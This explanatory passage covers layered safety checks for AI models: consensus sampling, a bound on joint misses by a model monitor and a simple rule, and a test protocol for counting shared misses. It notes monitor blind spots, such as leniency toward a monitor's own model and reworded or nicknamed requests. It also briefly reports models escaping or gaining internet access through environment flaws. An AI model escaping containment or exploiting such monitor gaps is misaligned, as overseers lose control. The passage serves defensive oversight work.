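Consensus sampling instead combines the models that write the answers, and doesn't require anyone to recognise a harmful answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe, though nobody needs to know which.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer y.
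2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and average the s lowest.
3. Return y with a probability equal to that average divided by the average over all k models.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

In one round, the chance of writing y is the average of the k models' probabilities for y. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the chance of returning y is the average of the s lowest of those probabilities. This is at most the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all harmful answers shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of the s safest models, and the risk over R rounds is at most R times that.

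With three models and s = 2, if two models give a harmful answer a probability of 0.1% and a faulty third gives it 90%, the chance of returning it in one round is 0.1%. If a second model has the same fault, the probabilities are 0.1%, 90% and 90%, and the chance rises to about 45%. The guarantee doesn't require the models to fail independently, but it does require s of them to be safe. A shared fault can make several models unsafe at once, and a fault in the parent of five sibling models makes all five unsafe.

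Setting s to 1 would keep the risk at 0.1% even in the second example, but the procedure would then return each answer only as often as the model least likely to give it, so it would refuse more often. The safe models also have to overlap, giving reasonable probabilities to some of the same answers. Siblings overlap a great deal but are likely to be safe or unsafe together. Models from different developers may share fewer faults but word their answers differently, which leads to more refusals. Every model must also compute the probability of answers it didn't write, which some commercial services don't allow.

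### A second check that might be perfect

Checks that don't use learned models differ most from the systems they monitor. They include limits on which files an agent can open, lists of permitted network addresses, and rules that compare a payment with an order. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends human review and rule-based checks alongside model judges with a different training history. Human reviewers bring different knowledge, but they are slow, and they can repeat a model's mistake if they rely on its summary.

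A simple rule has another advantage, which Littlewood and Rushby (2012) set out in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. A channel is what this account calls a check. Suppose check A misses a share p of harmful cases, and check B is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Let q be the probability that B is imperfect. Then

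joint miss rate ≤ p × q

Both checks can miss a case only if A misses it and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect was settled when it was built, so it doesn't depend on which case comes up. If A's miss rate p is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A misses a random case. Multiplying p by the probability that B is imperfect therefore gives an upper bound on the chance that both miss. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B misses every case that A misses. The two checks' miss rates can't be multiplied this way, because a hard case raises the chance of both misses at once.

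Suppose a language model monitor misses 5% of attempts to send confidential files out of a company. The second check is a rule that blocks all traffic to addresses outside a short list. After inspecting and testing the rule, the team estimates a 10% probability that it or its enforcement has any fault. The joint miss rate is then at most 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. If the second check were instead a model known to miss 10% of such attempts, the joint miss rate could be as high as 5%, because that model's misses might include all of the monitor's.

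The 0.5% is an average over the team's uncertainty. If the rule is perfect, no attempt gets past both checks, and if it isn't, up to 5% may. The estimates of p and q can also be wrong for a common reason, such as a misunderstanding of which files are confidential. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by setting aside a probability C that both checks are certain to fail, which gives a bound of

C + (1 − C) × p × q

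If C is 1%, the bound in the example rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%, and most of that 1.5% comes from the shared doubt.

A neural network rarely qualifies as check B, because one miss in testing proves that it is imperfect. q is then 1, so the bound is just p and the second check doesn't lower it. Even with no observed misses, it is hard to show that a network is perfect, because nobody can inspect its millions or billions of weights for faults, and "harmful" has no exact definition to prove it correct against. Researchers can prove narrow properties of small networks, such as that slight changes to an input won't change the answer, but this is far from proving that a check catches every harmful request.

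Simple checks can have faults too. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment had given Claude models internet access, and that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the environment's configuration. It added that OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. A realistic estimate of q includes setup errors and flaws in the underlying software. A simple rule also covers only what can be defined. Blocking unknown addresses doesn't stop an agent from damaging files inside the company, and a rule that blocked everything would miss nothing but would keep the agent from doing its work.

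### Counting joint misses

A team can measure how independent its checks are without knowing why they fail together. It needs a set of cases that people have confirmed to be harmful, and none of the checks should have been trained on those cases.

1. Set each check's threshold using separate harmless cases, so that the combined system raises a tolerable number of false alarms. Then leave the thresholds alone.
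2. Run every check on every harmful case, in the format it will have in use. Some cases should come from the agent the checks will watch, because a monitor can be more lenient towards its own model's actions.
3. Record each check's verdict separately, even if another check has already flagged the case.
4. Count each check's misses, the misses shared by each pair, and the cases that all the checks miss.
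5. Reread every joint miss to make sure the label is right, and look for what those cases have in common.
6. Run the later filters and human review as well, and count how many flagged cases they let go.

Suppose the team runs 600 cases and finds no joint miss. If the true joint miss rate is p, and the cases are independent draws, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

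(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.005

With 95% confidence, the joint miss rate is below about 0.5%. One joint miss in 600 would raise this upper limit to about 0.8%, and two to about 1.05%.

Even finding no shared misses in 600 cases doesn't show that the checks are independent. That result only limits the joint miss rate to 0.5%, and two independent checks that each miss 5% of cases would have a joint miss rate of 0.25%. They would share 1.5 misses on average in 600 cases and would share none only 22% of the time. If their error correlation were 0.3, they would share about ten on average. A test of this size can therefore expose a strong correlation, but lowering the limit to 0.25% takes about 1,200 cases with no shared misses.

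The effective number of test cases may be much smaller than the total. If 600 cases consist of 30 rewordings of each of 20 scenarios, and the checks respond alike to all rewordings of a scenario, the team has effectively tested only 20 cases. Twenty cases without a joint miss only show that the joint miss rate is below about 14%. A varied set written by people who didn't build the checks is more useful than a larger set of near-copies.

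The 0.5% limit applies only to cases like those tested. If all 600 requests name a dangerous substance, the limit doesn't cover requests that use a nickname for one. The team should report joint misses separately for each type of harm and each altered cue, and repeat the test when the agent, a monitor or the kind of work changes.
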